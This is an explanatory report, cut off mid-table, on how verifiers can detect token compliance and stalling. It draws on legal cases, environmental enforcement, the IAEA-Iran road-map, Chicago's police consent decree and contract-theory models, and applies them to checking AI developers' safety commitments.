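# Detecting Token Compliance with Specified Tasks under Inspection, with Application to AI Developers' Safety Commitments

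## What token compliance is and why it is hard to see

Token compliance means doing just enough to claim that a required task is done, without achieving the task's purpose. It can arise wherever one body must show that it has done work set by another, as in environmental permits, arms agreements, employment law and corporate promises. Outsiders need a way to distinguish it from genuine compliance.

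An American harassment case from 2000, *Madray v. Publix Supermarkets*, shows how an employer can meet a requirement on paper without serving its purpose. Under US law, an employer's liability for harassment at work can depend on whether it knew about the harassment and whether it took reasonable care to prevent it. The Supreme Court said in 1998 that it wanted this area of law to encourage anti-harassment policies and effective complaint procedures. Publix, a supermarket chain, had a well-publicised policy that named the proper channels for complaints, but an employee complained informally to three managers instead. The appeals court held that the company did not count as knowing because she had not used the named channels, even though the purpose of a complaints procedure is to inform management and three managers had been told. *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*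 (Krawiec, 2003), a law professor's review of compliance programmes, cites the case alongside others in which lower courts accepted a policy and a complaint procedure as sufficient proof of reasonable care. In one of them, the employer won with a policy, a procedure and a two-hour training session.

The *Madray* ruling leaves open whether Publix took its anti-harassment policy seriously. A company that wanted only a defence in court would have written much the same policy as one that wanted to stop harassment.

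### The terms

A verifier is a body, such as an inspectorate, a regulator, a court-appointed monitor or an auditor, that judges whether someone has completed a task. The regulated party is the state or company that must complete the task under a law, an agreement or its own public promise. A specified task is a named piece of work with a stated result and usually a date, such as fitting a filter to a particular chimney by the end of the year. The regulated party reaches substantive completion when it has achieved the task's purpose and the result works in practice, which in this example means that the filter is running and the smoke is clean.

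Stalling means doing a task partially or slowly to postpone either the work or the penalty for not doing it. It overlaps with token compliance but is not the same. A company that files a thin plan to gain six months is stalling, but if it files the same plan and considers the matter closed, it is a token performer because it isn't seeking a delay.

Neither of them need be acting in bad faith. Giles (2022), in *Next Generation Compliance*, draws on eight years as head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and observes that often nobody decides to break an environmental rule. Instead, the violation results from a series of poor choices, or of choices that nobody got around to making. A verifier who looks only for bad intent will therefore miss many violations.

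### Five forms

Sometimes a document has no practice behind it. By the time Krawiec wrote, more than 90% of Fortune 500 companies reported having an ethics code. In a 2001 study that Krawiec describes, Mark Schwartz interviewed 57 employees at four large Canadian companies, for about an hour each, about whether their company's code had changed anything they did. The overwhelming majority said it had not, and some had never referred to it. This is weak evidence, because people may not notice what influences them, but nobody could give a specific example of changed behaviour.

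In other cases the regulated party does only the easy part of what is required. Giles describes companies that install pollution controls but don't operate them properly, which can raise emissions to many times the permitted level. Installation is a one-time purchase that an inspector can see, while proper operation costs money every day, and on most days no inspector is there.

Work can also stop when the inspection ends. Suppose a factory must treat its waste water, and the owner runs the treatment plant on the morning of the visit and switches it off that afternoon to save electricity. Everything the inspector wrote down is true, and the owner has shown that the factory can do the whole task for at least a morning.

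A party may also repeatedly postpone completing the task. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, a founding paper in the sociology of organisations, list promising reform as one way an organisation can cope with a gap between its official structure and its actual work. They add that an organisation that promises reform concedes that its present arrangements are deficient. In this situation, the verifier knows that the task is unfinished but not whether the party is unable or unwilling to finish it.

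The oddest form of token compliance is following a requirement literally in a way that defeats its purpose. Many American employers run diversity training, which is supposed to reduce prejudice at work. In 1992 a court admitted as evidence of discrimination some remarks about stereotypes that managers had made in such a session at the consultant's request. Krawiec recounts that legal advisers then told employers to keep prejudice and stereotypes out of the discussion and to draft the materials with a future lawsuit in mind. An employer that follows this advice can hold every session it promised without discussing the prejudice the training is supposed to reduce.

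### Why observation alone does not settle the matter

A verifier mostly sees written policies, the access it is given, new hires and training days. Honest parties produce all of these, but token performers can too, often for much less than the real work would cost. Krawiec's core argument about corporate compliance programmes is that the outward signs of an effective programme are easy to mimic, while courts and regulators have great trouble judging real effectiveness, particularly after the event.

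A piece of evidence is informative to the extent that honest parties produce it more often than token performers do. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 companies are token performers, and that 95% of the honest companies and 90% of the token performers have a written policy. Then 665 honest companies and 270 token performers have one, so a verifier who has read a company's policy should lower the probability that it is a token performer only from 30% to about 29%. Ten more documents of the same kind would add little, because a company that can produce one for show can produce the others too.

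Now suppose the verifier tests the result itself, and 90% of the honest companies and 20% of the token performers pass. Of the 690 companies that pass, 60 are token performers, or about 9%. These figures are invented, but they show why a verifier learns more from one test that is hard to fake than from many documents.

Whether such a test exists depends on the task. Meyer and Rowan note that customers and governments can inspect each car and reject it, but nobody can so easily discredit a high school graduate, so schools come to rely on certificates and correct procedure for their standing. They add that this difficulty is partly a matter of choice, because organisations and the people around them often redefine a service so that its results become vaguer and outsiders have less right to inspect them.

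Verifiers can also badly misjudge how common noncompliance is. Giles reports that senior American environmental officials often assure the public that almost all companies comply and that the trouble lies mainly with small ones. Officials have held this belief for decades, though their own agency's records contradict it. The rate of serious noncompliance is 25% or more for most rules, and among large facilities it is 50% to 70% or higher for many rules with big health consequences. For many other rules, the EPA does not know the rate. These figures cover violations of every kind, so they can't be used to work out how much of the total is token compliance.

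### Two errors and their costs

A verifier can miss a violation, or it can raise a false alarm, which is a finding of token compliance against a party that was complying or could not do more. In the example above, the test of results misses 60 of the 300 token performers and wrongly fails 70 of the 700 honest companies. A stricter pass mark would catch more of the 300 but also fail more of the 700. The verifier needs better evidence to reduce both errors at once.

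When a verifier misses a violation, the harm that the task was meant to prevent can still happen. Giles gives the example of Freedom Industries, which failed to inspect and repair corroding tanks and containment walls. Chemicals then spilled into the main source of drinking water for Charleston, West Virginia, and shut it down for days. The regulated party also gains from the error by saving the cost of the work. Krawiec argues that it may be rewarded as well, because courts reduce the liability of firms that appear to have good programmes, and customers and investors think better of them.

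A false alarm punishes a party that did nothing wrong, and if the party could not have done more, the penalty produces no extra work. Fear of a false alarm also leads companies to spend money. Some violation will eventually occur in any large organisation, so even a company sincerely committed to the law has reason to buy whatever extra programmes its competitors have, useful or not, to protect itself when that happens. Krawiec counts this spending as one of the two main harms of the American system. Meyer and Rowan hold that inspection itself also lowers morale and confidence, and describe it as a public act that breaks the assumption that everyone is competent and acting in good faith.

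False alarms also weaken the reason to comply. Let *c* be the extra cost of doing the real work, *d* the detection probability (the chance that the verifier catches a token performer), *a* the chance that it wrongly accuses an honest one, and *F* the penalty in either case. A token performer expects to pay *dF* and an honest party *aF*. If money is all that counts, the real work is worth doing only when

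*c* < (*d* − *a*)*F*.

With a penalty of $10 million, a detection probability of 60% and no false alarms, a company has reason to spend up to $6 million on the real work. If the verifier also wrongly accuses one honest company in five, that limit falls to $4 million, the same as with a detection probability of 40% and no false alarms.

### Where the idea comes from

Social scientists came to this subject by asking why organisations have so much formal structure, such as departments, written policies and reporting lines. Meyer and Rowan answered that organisations adopt much of it because society expects it, and that they gain legitimacy, money and better odds of survival by doing so, whether or not the structure helps. The usual theory, that formal structure exists to coordinate work, did not fit what researchers kept finding, which was that organisations ignored their own rules and left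 decisions unimplemented. Since the structure often gets in the way of the work, organisations "decouple" it: they keep the official structure in place for outsiders while staff do the work some other way. Inspection would expose the gap, so organisations keep inspection to a minimum or make it ceremonial. Accrediting agencies, boards of trustees and government bodies frequently accept credentials and vague goals at face value, because that is easier and more stable than checking.

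Meyer and Rowan offered this as theory. They illustrated it with hospitals that avoid information on cure rates and schools that play down measures of achievement, and left others to test their six propositions. They declined to call decoupling fraud. Staff who keep up the official picture often also work hard to make things function, and Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society worse overall. A verifier who finds a procedure unused therefore cannot conclude from that alone that the organisation is neglecting the procedure's purpose.

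Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, asked which laws encourage this response. The American Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited discrimination at work without clearly defining it, so employers had to decide for themselves what counted as compliance. Edelman's 1992 article, *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures*, used a nationwide survey of employers to study the offices and rules they created in response. According to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, a podcast episode on her work, the article identifies three features of a law that leave organisations to work out its meaning: ambiguous wording, a focus on procedures, and weak enforcement. If an employer's new arrangement, such as an office, survived legal challenge, other employers copied it.

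A 1999 article by Edelman and two co-authors extended the argument to the courts. Employers had come to believe that an internal grievance procedure would protect them from liability, even if it did little about discrimination, and some judges began to accept such procedures as evidence of reasonable effort. These judges, acting as verifiers, had in effect taken their standard from the employers they were judging, which is close to what happened in *Madray*. *Working Law* (Edelman, 2016) developed this into a general theory with three contributing factors: ambiguous law, a lack of clear measures of outcome, and legal intermediaries (the professionals who stand between a law and the organisations it governs).

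Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditing can add another layer of token compliance. Auditing in Britain had spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and much of the public sector, where auditors could not easily judge the quality of the work, so they tended to check the organisation's own systems of control instead. Power called the result a ritual of verification, which reassures those who rely on it and pushes organisations to make themselves easy to audit. He based the argument on his interpretation of British institutions and other people's research, and did not measure whether audited bodies performed better or worse.

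Krawiec came closest to asking whether any of this affects conduct. American sentencing guidelines reduce the penalty for a convicted company that has an "effective" compliance programme, but Krawiec found only three large studies that tested the kind of programme the guidelines recommend. None found that it deterred violations. In the earliest, M. Cash Mathews examined the actions that four federal agencies took against 485 corporations from 1973 to 1980, and found little relationship between codes of conduct and violations. In the most recent, Marie McKendall and two colleagues compared companies' programmes with their breaches of workplace safety law. Their one robust finding was that companies with more of the recommended structures had more wilful and repeated violations. The researchers speculated that some managements use such programmes as cover. Companies may also adopt programmes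 because they are already in trouble, and a correlation cannot distinguish between these explanations. Three studies that find no benefit are weak evidence that there is none, and Krawiec concludes only that the law rewards these programmes without good evidence that they work.

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made many of their safety commitments in documents called safety frameworks. In these, each company sets out how it will assess and respond to severe risks from its models. The company usually chooses the wording and holds most of the evidence, and there is no agreed measure of when a model is safe enough. An outsider who reads the framework may still have no way of knowing whether the company followed it.

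## Defining a task so that completion can be checked

The wording of a task limits what a verifier can hold the regulated party to. If a company promises only to take safety seriously, no inspection can show that it broke the promise. More specific wording helps, but how much depends on what it specifies.

### Activities, outputs and outcomes

A requirement can specify an activity, an output, or an outcome. An activity is something the regulated party must do, such as hold a training session. An output is something the party must produce, such as a working device. An outcome is the change in the world that the work is meant to bring about.

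Chicago's pedestrian crossings show the difference between an activity, an output and an outcome. Blind residents sued the city in 2019 over crossing signals they could not use, and in 2025 a federal court ordered it to install thousands of accessible signals over ten years. Installing them is the activity, the signals are the output, and the outcome is that a blind person can cross the road safely alone. According to Legal Reader's *Monitor Reports on Chicago’s Compliance with Accessible Pedestrian Signal Court Order*, the city fitted signals at 78 intersections in the first year, eight more than the order required. The court's monitor inspected 103 intersections, some of which must have been older installations, and found none that fully met the technical requirements. Many devices were badly placed or did not work properly. A verifier who only counted intersections would have reported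 that the city was ahead of schedule. This need not be token compliance, since even the plaintiffs' lawyers called the city's progress encouraging.

A token performer can meet an activity requirement without achieving its purpose. For example, it can hold the training session, keep the attendance sheet and teach nothing, and the verifier must still record the task as done. The advantage of such requirements is that an honest party rarely fails them through bad luck, because a party nearly always controls its own activities.

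Under an output requirement, the token performer can deliver whatever meets the specification with the least effort, or do the easy cases first and report the total. The verifier can test the output, but only against the specification.

Outcomes are harder to fake, though a party can sometimes achieve one in a way nobody wanted. A police force that must stop wrongful raids on homes can raid fewer homes. Chicago police carried out nearly 1,400 home searches in 2019 and 230 in 2025. *Chicago PD superintendent* (Charles) reports that a federal judge asked the superintendent whether this was a good result if it left weapons and drugs in people's homes, and he conceded the point. The fall may have other causes, since it followed a notorious mistaken raid in 2019, and violent crime has also dropped since 2020.

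Outcomes also depend on events that the regulated party does not control. In surveys by the independent monitors of the Chicago police, trust in the force was 37% in early 2020, 20% in 2022 and 35% in 2024. Between the first two surveys, a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd and protests spread across the country. A verifier who judged the Chicago police on trust alone would have marked them as failing in 2022, probably in part because of a killing by another city's police.

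### The 2015 road-map between Iran and the IAEA

A party can complete every required activity on time and still leave the underlying question open. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes, had worried since 2002 that Iran was hiding work on nuclear weapons, and in 2011 it set out its evidence in 12 areas. The IAEA's *Road-map for the Clarification of Past and Present Outstanding Issues* (2015), which the two sides signed on 14 July, required Iran to supply written explanations by 15 August and the agency to send back questions by 15 September. Experts would then meet in Tehran. A separate arrangement covered Parchin, a military complex. All of this was due by 15 October, and the agency would deliver its final assessment by 15 December.

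These steps are activities, and the published text mentions resolving the issues only as their aim. No step depends on whether Iran's explanations are true or complete.

The IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) records that Iran and the agency carried out all the agreed activities on schedule, and it settled some matters. The agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to building a nuclear bomb until the end of 2003, and that some work continued afterwards. The work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and the acquisition of certain skills, and the agency had no credible indications of any after 2009. Iran had declared that no such programme existed, so the agency's main conclusion contradicted Iran's own account. The agency already held substantial evidence when the road-map began.

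Other matters stayed open. The agency had received no new information on three of the 12 areas since 2011. Iran declined to discuss some of its computer modelling, saying the work had conventional military uses.

The agency made the least progress at Parchin. It suspected that a building there had held a large steel chamber for explosives tests, and it first asked for access in February 2012. Later satellite images appeared to show Iran replacing parts of the building's walls and roof, demolishing five nearby structures and scraping the ground over a wide area. When the agency's head finally visited in September 2015, the chamber was not there. Iran said the building had always stored chemicals for making explosives, but samples taken there contained no trace of them. The agency concluded that the evidence did not support Iran's account and that the work at the site had "seriously undermined"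 its ability to verify anything. The visit and the sampling still counted as completed activities.

On 15 December the IAEA's governing board adopted a resolution, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action implementation and verification and monitoring* (2015), noting that the activities were done on schedule and that this closed the board's consideration of the matter. The governors had the final assessment in front of them, and nobody had misled them. In the same resolution they welcomed the new agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, and they may have cared more about that than about the past.

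Questions about Iran's past nuclear work resurfaced after the 2015 assessment, when inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in 2019 and 2020 (IAEA, 2025). The assessment had already named one of them, Marivan, as the site of a large explosives experiment. According to UN News (2025), the agency's head said in June 2025 that all three had belonged to a structured nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s and involved undeclared nuclear material, and that Iran had offered no technically credible explanation for the particles. Iran blamed sabotage. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* notes that the agency still saw no credible indications of a current undeclared programme.

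Iran did what the published text of the road-map required, so it would be odd to accuse it of breaking the agreement. If one of the tasks had been to enable the agency to confirm the Parchin building's purpose, that task would still have been unfinished on 15 October. Iran might have refused to sign a plan with that test, but its refusal would also have been informative.

### Why effort moves to whatever is measured

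When a verifier can measure only part of a task, attaching large rewards or penalties to that part can make the result worse. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while critics expect them to drop whatever the test leaves out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. The paper also mentions a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

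In a simplified version of their model, an agent spends *m* hours on a task that someone measures and *u* hours on one that nobody measures. The agent receives a fixed wage *β* plus a reward *α* for each measured hour. (The paper adds random error to the measurement, which matters when the agent dislikes risk.) The effort costs the agent *c*(*m* + *u*), which depends only on total hours, and each extra hour costs more than the one before. Unmeasured work earns no reward, but it may be worth something to the agent through pride or conscience, written *g*(*u*), and each extra hour of it is worth less than the one before. The agent chooses *m* and *u* to maximise

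*β* + *αm* + *g*(*u*) − *c*(*m* + *u*).

If the agent does some of both tasks, the last hour spent on each must bring the same return, because otherwise the agent would move an hour from one to the other. Writing *g*′(*u*) for the value of the last unmeasured hour, this gives

*g*′(*u*) = *α*.

The agent stops doing unmeasured work once another hour of it is worth less than the reward for an hour of measured work. Raising the reward makes the agent stop sooner, so *u* falls.

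Suppose an agent willingly works 40 hours a week, each extra dollar of hourly reward adds one hour to its total work, and the last unmeasured hour is worth 20 − *u* dollars. These assumptions give the following hours.

| Reward per measured hour | Measured hours | Unmeasured hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| $5 | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| $10 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| $20 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

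At $10 an hour, the unmeasured work has halved, but the scheme looks like a success because the measured work has doubled and the total has risen by a quarter.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when an essential task cannot be measured, the best contract can be a fixed sum with no bonus for the tasks that can be measured. If a home renovation is worthless without careful work, and nobody can measure care, the best contract has no bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common and disruptive. The proof assumes that a contractor on a fixed wage will do a reasonable amount of work and divide it as the customer prefers. A token performer will not do this, so a verifier cannot solve the problem just by removing the reward. The other remedies in the model are to restrict the activities that compete for the agent's time, or to give the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people,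 so that, for example, the staff who test a product's safety are not also earning bonuses for launching it quickly.

The paper's evidence is indirect. Research had found that electronics firms were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents on commission, when individual sales were hard to measure. This fits the model, but it describes how firms organise work and does not show anyone neglecting an unmeasured task.

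### Chicago's three levels of compliance

A verifier can also grade paperwork and practice separately. American courts do this in police consent decrees, which are settlements that a judge enforces and an independent monitor checks. Illinois sued Chicago in 2017 over civil rights abuses by its police, and the resulting decree took effect in March 2019. The Independent Monitoring Team's *Independent Monitoring Report 13* (2026) sets out three levels of compliance for each numbered paragraph of the decree. The city typically reaches preliminary compliance by writing an adequate policy, secondary compliance by training its staff on the policy, and full compliance by putting the reform into practice. The monitors treat the city as not complying until it supplies proof that it is. Once the court finds full and effective compliance, the city must maintain it for one or two years.

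The levels are cumulative, so a paragraph in full compliance also counts towards the two lower levels. The table covers the 552 original paragraphs that the monitors assess. Its figures come from the Independent Monitoring Team's *Independent Monitoring Report 12*, the team's next report, and Hecke's (2026) account of the fourteenth report, *CPD reaches preliminary compliance with 99% of federal consent decree requirements*.

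| Position at the end of | At least preliminary | At least secondary | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 94% | 66% | 23% |
| December 2025 | 97% | 72% | 26% |
| June 2026 | 99% | 78% | 34% |

In June 2026, 118 paragraphs had an adequate policy but not adequate training. Another 240 had both, but the city had not yet shown that officers followed the policy. Together these make up 65% of the original decree. If the monitors had graded only policies, the city would have looked almost finished.

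People describing the same report choose between these figures. Hecke's headline gave 99%. The next morning, WTTW News' *CPD Now in Full Compliance With 32% of Consent Decree* (2026) counted all 609 paragraphs, including later additions on street stops. On that count, 41% of paragraphs had reached only secondary compliance, 25% only preliminary compliance, and 1% no level. When the Chicago Police Department summarised the previous report, it led with "some level of compliance" in 95% of paragraphs; full compliance was then 25%.

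A gap between the levels can mean token compliance, but it can also mean that the work is still under way, since a force has to write a policy before it can follow one. Movement over time helps to distinguish the two. WTTW News' *Federal Court Monitor* put full compliance at about 7% in 2024, and 42 paragraphs reached it in the first half of 2026. A force content with paperwork would have left those paragraphs at the lower levels. In February 2026, however, the judge called the pace too slow, according to WTTW News' *Chicago Police Department’s Compliance With Consent Decree ‘Too Slow’* (2026).

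The percentages also give every paragraph the same weight, although the monitors note that some require far more work than others. Less than a month after the 99% figure appeared, the reform groups whose lawsuit helped bring about the decree accused the police of breaching one of its core reforms. WTTW News' *CPD’s Refusal to Allow Outside Agency to Investigate Deaths Caused by Officers* (2026) reports that the groups planned to ask the judge to order swift compliance.

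### Precise rules and broad standards

Giles argues that the design of a rule affects compliance more than anything inspectors do afterwards. This contradicts the assumption of most people in environmental policy that officials write a standard and enforcers then make companies meet it. Giles thinks a well-designed rule makes compliance the default and needs little enforcement, and that enforcement cannot fix a rule that leaves companies room to evade it.

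Her evidence is eight case studies, four successes and four failures. Two cover coal-fired power stations. Compliance with the Acid Rain Program is over 99%, whereas Giles counts New Source Review among the disasters. The Acid Rain Program makes power stations measure their sulphur dioxide continuously and hold a permit for every ton, and it fines them a fixed amount for each ton beyond their permits. New Source Review requires modern pollution controls when an owner substantially modifies a plant but not for routine maintenance, and the owner is the first to decide which a project is.

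This comparison holds the industry constant, which makes it more persuasive than most. But Giles chose the cases, and the two rules differ in more than design. Sulphur dioxide leaves through a chimney, where an instrument can measure it, while what counts as a "modification" is a matter of judgement. Some of what she credits to good design may come from regulating something easy to measure, which officials who oversee police conduct or corporate safety can't always do.

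Her argument also faces an old objection: a party can obey a precise rule and still defeat its purpose, while a broad standard leads to endless argument about what it means. Both have happened in Chicago. The police finished several online courses with completion rates above 95%. Those rates are precise and checkable, but they show only that officers reached the last screen. The word "timely" in the decree's rules on responding to people in crisis had no working definition until late 2025, and for more than six years the city had not reached even preliminary compliance with the six paragraphs concerned.

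The objection is weak when the rule precisely specifies the outcome itself. A power station that obeys its sulphur limit has cut its sulphur, which was the purpose. The objection is much stronger when nobody can measure the outcome and the rule writer must specify an activity or an output instead. A sensible compromise in that case is to be precise about scope, evidence and dates, where vagueness mostly helps the party that wants to delay. The rule would also state its purpose and let a named judge reject work that plainly fails to serve it. Honest parties could not be sure in advance what the judge would accept, but requiring the judge to give written reasons would remove some of that uncertainty.

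### The parts of a checkable task

A checkable task needs a defined result, scope, evidence, date, judge and rule for partial completion. The result is what must be true at the end, and the scope is the people, places or systems the task covers.

The evidence is what the regulated party must show to prove that it completed the task. Chicago has to train new police supervisors within a set six-month period, but the monitors found that the force's records did not make clear whether or when each supervisor had finished.

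A deadline is of little use if missing it has no consequences. The decree required a crisis intervention plan within a year of March 2019, but the plan was still a draft in April 2026. The monitors can recommend that the judge punish the city, but as of February 2026 they had never done so.

Someone other than the regulated party should judge whether a task is complete, and the task should specify what counts as partial completion. Cleveland's police decree shows what can happen otherwise. In February 2026 the city and the US Justice Department asked a court to end the decree on the ground of "substantial compliance". The judge observed that the city was claiming to have met only the most important requirements. According to News 5 Cleveland's *Monitor*, the monitor had documented substantial compliance in the paragraphs on use of force, crisis intervention and officer support, but not in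 seven other sections.

Suppose an AI company makes a common promise, to "train staff on the new policy". It has 400 staff who work on its models, and the policy tells them to report any safety incident to a named officer within 24 hours. As worded, the company could keep its promise by emailing everyone a slideshow. A checkable version might read as follows.

| Part | Checkable version |
|---|---|
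| Result | Staff who encounter a safety incident report it to the named officer within 24 hours, in enough detail for the officer to act. |
| Scope | All 400 people who train, test or run the models, including contractors and night staff. |
| Evidence | Training records for all 400, and the results of 40 unannounced exercises, each of which presents one person with a staged incident. |
| Date | Training ends by 31 March. The exercises run from 1 April to 30 June. |
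| Judge | An outside auditor chooses the 40 people at random, without telling the company, and decides whether each report is adequate. |
| Partial completion | The task is complete if the records are complete and at least 36 of the 40 people report properly. If the records are complete but fewer than 36 do so, the auditor publishes the status "trained, not yet in practice", and the company has until 30 September to retrain staff and pass 40 new exercises. A second failure counts as a missed task. |

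The pass mark is below 40 because even well-trained people sometimes make mistakes. The published status keeps the company from describing completed training as a completed task, and the second deadline keeps it from staying at that stage indefinitely.

The company could still drill its staff to recognise the auditor's exercises and neglect everything else. The auditor can make this harder by varying the staged incidents. It can also take real incidents that came to light another way, such as through a customer's complaint, and check whether any staff member had reported them first.

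## Setting deadlines that do not reward delay

A party that misses a deadline usually asks for a new one. If the verifier agrees whenever it sees some progress, the party can put off the real work indefinitely by making a little progress before each deadline.

### What delay is worth

Postponing costly work saves a party money even if it eventually does the work. Suppose a factory must fit a $10 million filter and can earn 5% a year on the money until then. Each year of delay earns the factory $500,000 and saves it the cost of running the filter. During the delay, a new government may also drop the requirement, or the officials who understood the case may leave.

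Some parties delay because they benefit from the work and finishing would end it. *Don't Kill the Goose that Lays the Golden Eggs*, an economic model of project management, shows that delay becomes the best choice for a manager who draws private benefits from working on a project. Others hide that they could already comply. *Screening for breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2020) models an agent who prefers the old technology and is the only one who sees when a better one arrives. Under some conditions, the best policy is a deadline after which the agent is worse off unless it has disclosed the new technology.

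An extension gives the party more of whatever it gains from delay. If the verifier grants extensions for progress, the party can get one by taking the easiest step that the verifier will accept as progress.

### Five milestones

Suppose a task has five milestones. The first four require 1 unit of effort each and the last requires 10. A party that completes them in order passes four of the five after 4/14, or 29%, of the work. A verifier who counts milestones will then think the task is 80% done.

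Suppose that the verifier has 14 months of extra time to give out as milestones are passed, that each month of delay is worth 1 unit of effort to the party, and that the party never intends to do the hard step. If each of the five milestones earns an equal share of the time, 2.8 months, the party can complete the four easy ones with 4 units of effort and earn 11.2 months, a net gain of 7.2 units. If the verifier weights the milestones by effort, the same four steps earn only 4 months, so the party gains nothing by stalling. If the hard milestone comes first, the party must put in 10 units of effort before it earns any time. A party that is stalling will not start, and the verifier learns at the first deadline, instead of the fifth, that the hard step will not be done.

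| Order and weighting | Credit after 4 units (29% of the work) | Extra time earned by then | Credit after 10 units (71% of the work) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy steps first, equal credit | 80% | 11.2 months | 80% |
| Easy steps first, credit by effort | 29% | 4 months | 29% |
| Hard step first, equal credit | 0% | None | 20% |
| Hard step first, credit by effort | 0% | None | 71% |

The last column matters to an honest party. If the hard step comes first but earns only the same credit as every other step, a party that has done 71% of the work looks as if it has barely begun. Weighting credit by effort as well corrects this, although the party still earns no credit until it finishes the hard step. Some tasks also have a fixed order. For example, a developer can't test a filter before installing it.

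Weighting steps by effort requires estimating that effort, and the regulated party usually knows most about it and gains by overstating how much the easy steps take. The verifier can compare the estimate with the effort similar work took elsewhere, and can check any request for more time against the effort that remains. Suppose a party took four months over the four easy steps, and the last step takes two and a half times as much effort as those four combined. If the party now asks for two months to finish, it is proposing to work five times as fast as before, so either the estimates are wrong or it will soon ask for another extension.

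Letting the party choose its own interim deadlines brings back some of the reward for delay. In *Setting Interim Deadlines to Persuade* (2022), an agent reports its own progress to a sponsor who would not otherwise find the project attractive. The agent sets the interim deadline so that the sponsor is only just willing to continue.

### Progress that only the party can see

The verifier often can't tell whether the party has passed a milestone and must rely on the party's own reports. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, cite a survey in which 86% of software practitioners had come across false reports at work. They ask whether a sponsor can still use self-reports when they may be false.

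In their model, a sponsor pays an agent to complete a project that everyone knows to be feasible. While the agent works, a breakthrough arrives at random at rate *λ*, so the average wait is 1/*λ*. The agent can instead divert the budget to its own purposes, which stops all progress and is worth *φ* a month to the agent. Running the project costs *c* a month, and the finished project is worth *Π*. The agent has no money of its own, so the sponsor can withhold a reward but cannot fine it. The sponsor can commit in advance to any contract.

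If the project needs only one breakthrough, the best contract has a single deadline and a reward that shrinks as the deadline approaches. The deadline is

*T* = (1/*λ*) ln((*λΠ* − *c*)/*φ*).

Suppose a project is worth $10 million, costs $200,000 a month and takes ten months on average. If diverting the budget is worth $100,000 a month to the agent, the deadline is 20.8 months and the project succeeds 87.5% of the time. If diverting it is worth $200,000 a month, the deadline falls to 13.9 months and the success rate to 75%. A longer deadline gives the agent more time to finish the work but also more time to divert the budget, so the sponsor must offer a larger reward to keep the agent working.

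A single deadline works badly when the project needs two breakthroughs and only the agent sees the first. At the same average pace, an agent with two months left has an 18% chance of finishing if it needs one more breakthrough, but less than 2% if it needs both. With one month left, the chances are 9.5% and 0.5%. An agent that has not made the first breakthrough therefore gives up before the deadline and diverts the rest of the budget. The sponsor would like to cancel such projects early, but if it announces that it will, the agent will claim to have made the first breakthrough.

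In Green and Taylor's solution, the sponsor funds the work without asking for reports until a soft deadline. On that date, the agent must report whether it has made the first breakthrough, but it can admit that it hasn't without immediately losing the project. If it reports a breakthrough, it gets a short final period, say eight months, and the sponsor cancels the project if it is unfinished by the end. If it reports no breakthrough, it goes on probation, during which the sponsor may cancel the project at random, with a constant probability per unit of time. If the agent reports the breakthrough before the project is cancelled, it gets the full eight months to finish.

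The sponsor sets the chance of cancellation at about 12% each month, so that probation would last eight months on average if no breakthrough came. An agent with no progress gains nothing by falsely reporting progress, because it could live off the budget for eight months if it lied and for the same time on average if it told the truth. An agent with real progress prefers the certain eight months to the risk of earlier cancellation, because it has a good chance of finishing in that time. Probation also keeps a late agent working, because it would still have time for the second stage after a breakthrough.

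Green and Taylor also find that the sponsor does better if the agent must complete a small chore, such as paperwork, to report progress after the soft deadline. The sponsor also does better if the first stage is somewhat harder than the second, which supports putting hard work early. If the first stage is much harder, the advantage shrinks, because the project is then close to a single stage with no useful checkpoint. Green and Taylor do not work out the best ratio of difficulty between the stages, so their result does not show whether a split of 10 to 4 is too uneven.

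This is a mathematical argument with no data behind it, and regulators differ from sponsors. A regulator rarely pays for the work and can't cancel a legal duty, so its equivalent of cancellation is imposing a fine or revoking a permit. Courts would probably object if a regulator drew lots to decide which late companies to punish. American research funders warn vaguely that grantees may lose their money if they report late, which Green and Taylor liken to probation. But a vague threat is weaker than a random one, because the threatened party may expect to talk its way out of the penalty.

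The sponsor's ability to commit in advance matters even more. Feng, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns*, study projects that suffer random setbacks, which only the contractor sees. Under the best contract, the sponsor again cancels some late projects at random and extends the others. But once a project is late, the sponsor would always rather extend it, because the finished project is worth more to it than the remaining work costs. A sponsor that cannot commit in advance therefore grants a longer schedule from the start, even though the project is worth less to it than if it could commit.

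Overruns occur even under the best contract in that model. *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026) reaches a related result for projects whose progress everyone can see. Under the best contract, a sponsor who cannot observe effort accepts slower work and a less ambitious target than one who can. A verifier therefore cannot treat every overrun as stalling.

### An expert who wants the work to last

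Madsen (2022), in *Designing Deadlines*, considers a firm running a project of uncertain scope. An expert knows more about the project's state than the firm does, but conceals that the project should end in order to stay employed. Madsen finds that the best long-term contract combines a deadline with incentive payments that decline as the deadline approaches.

The payments compensate the expert for telling the truth. Suppose the expert earns $50,000 a month and has 12 months left before the deadline. If the firm pays $600,000 for reporting that the work is done, the expert loses nothing by reporting it. With three months left, $150,000 is enough. Without a deadline, the firm would have to match an income that might never end.

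In a talk that the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute wrote up, Madsen applied this to a consultant who looks for ways to cut a firm's costs. The table lists four contracts and their net value to the firm.

| Contract | Value to the firm |
|---|---|
| The firm can end the work at any time | $1.5 million |
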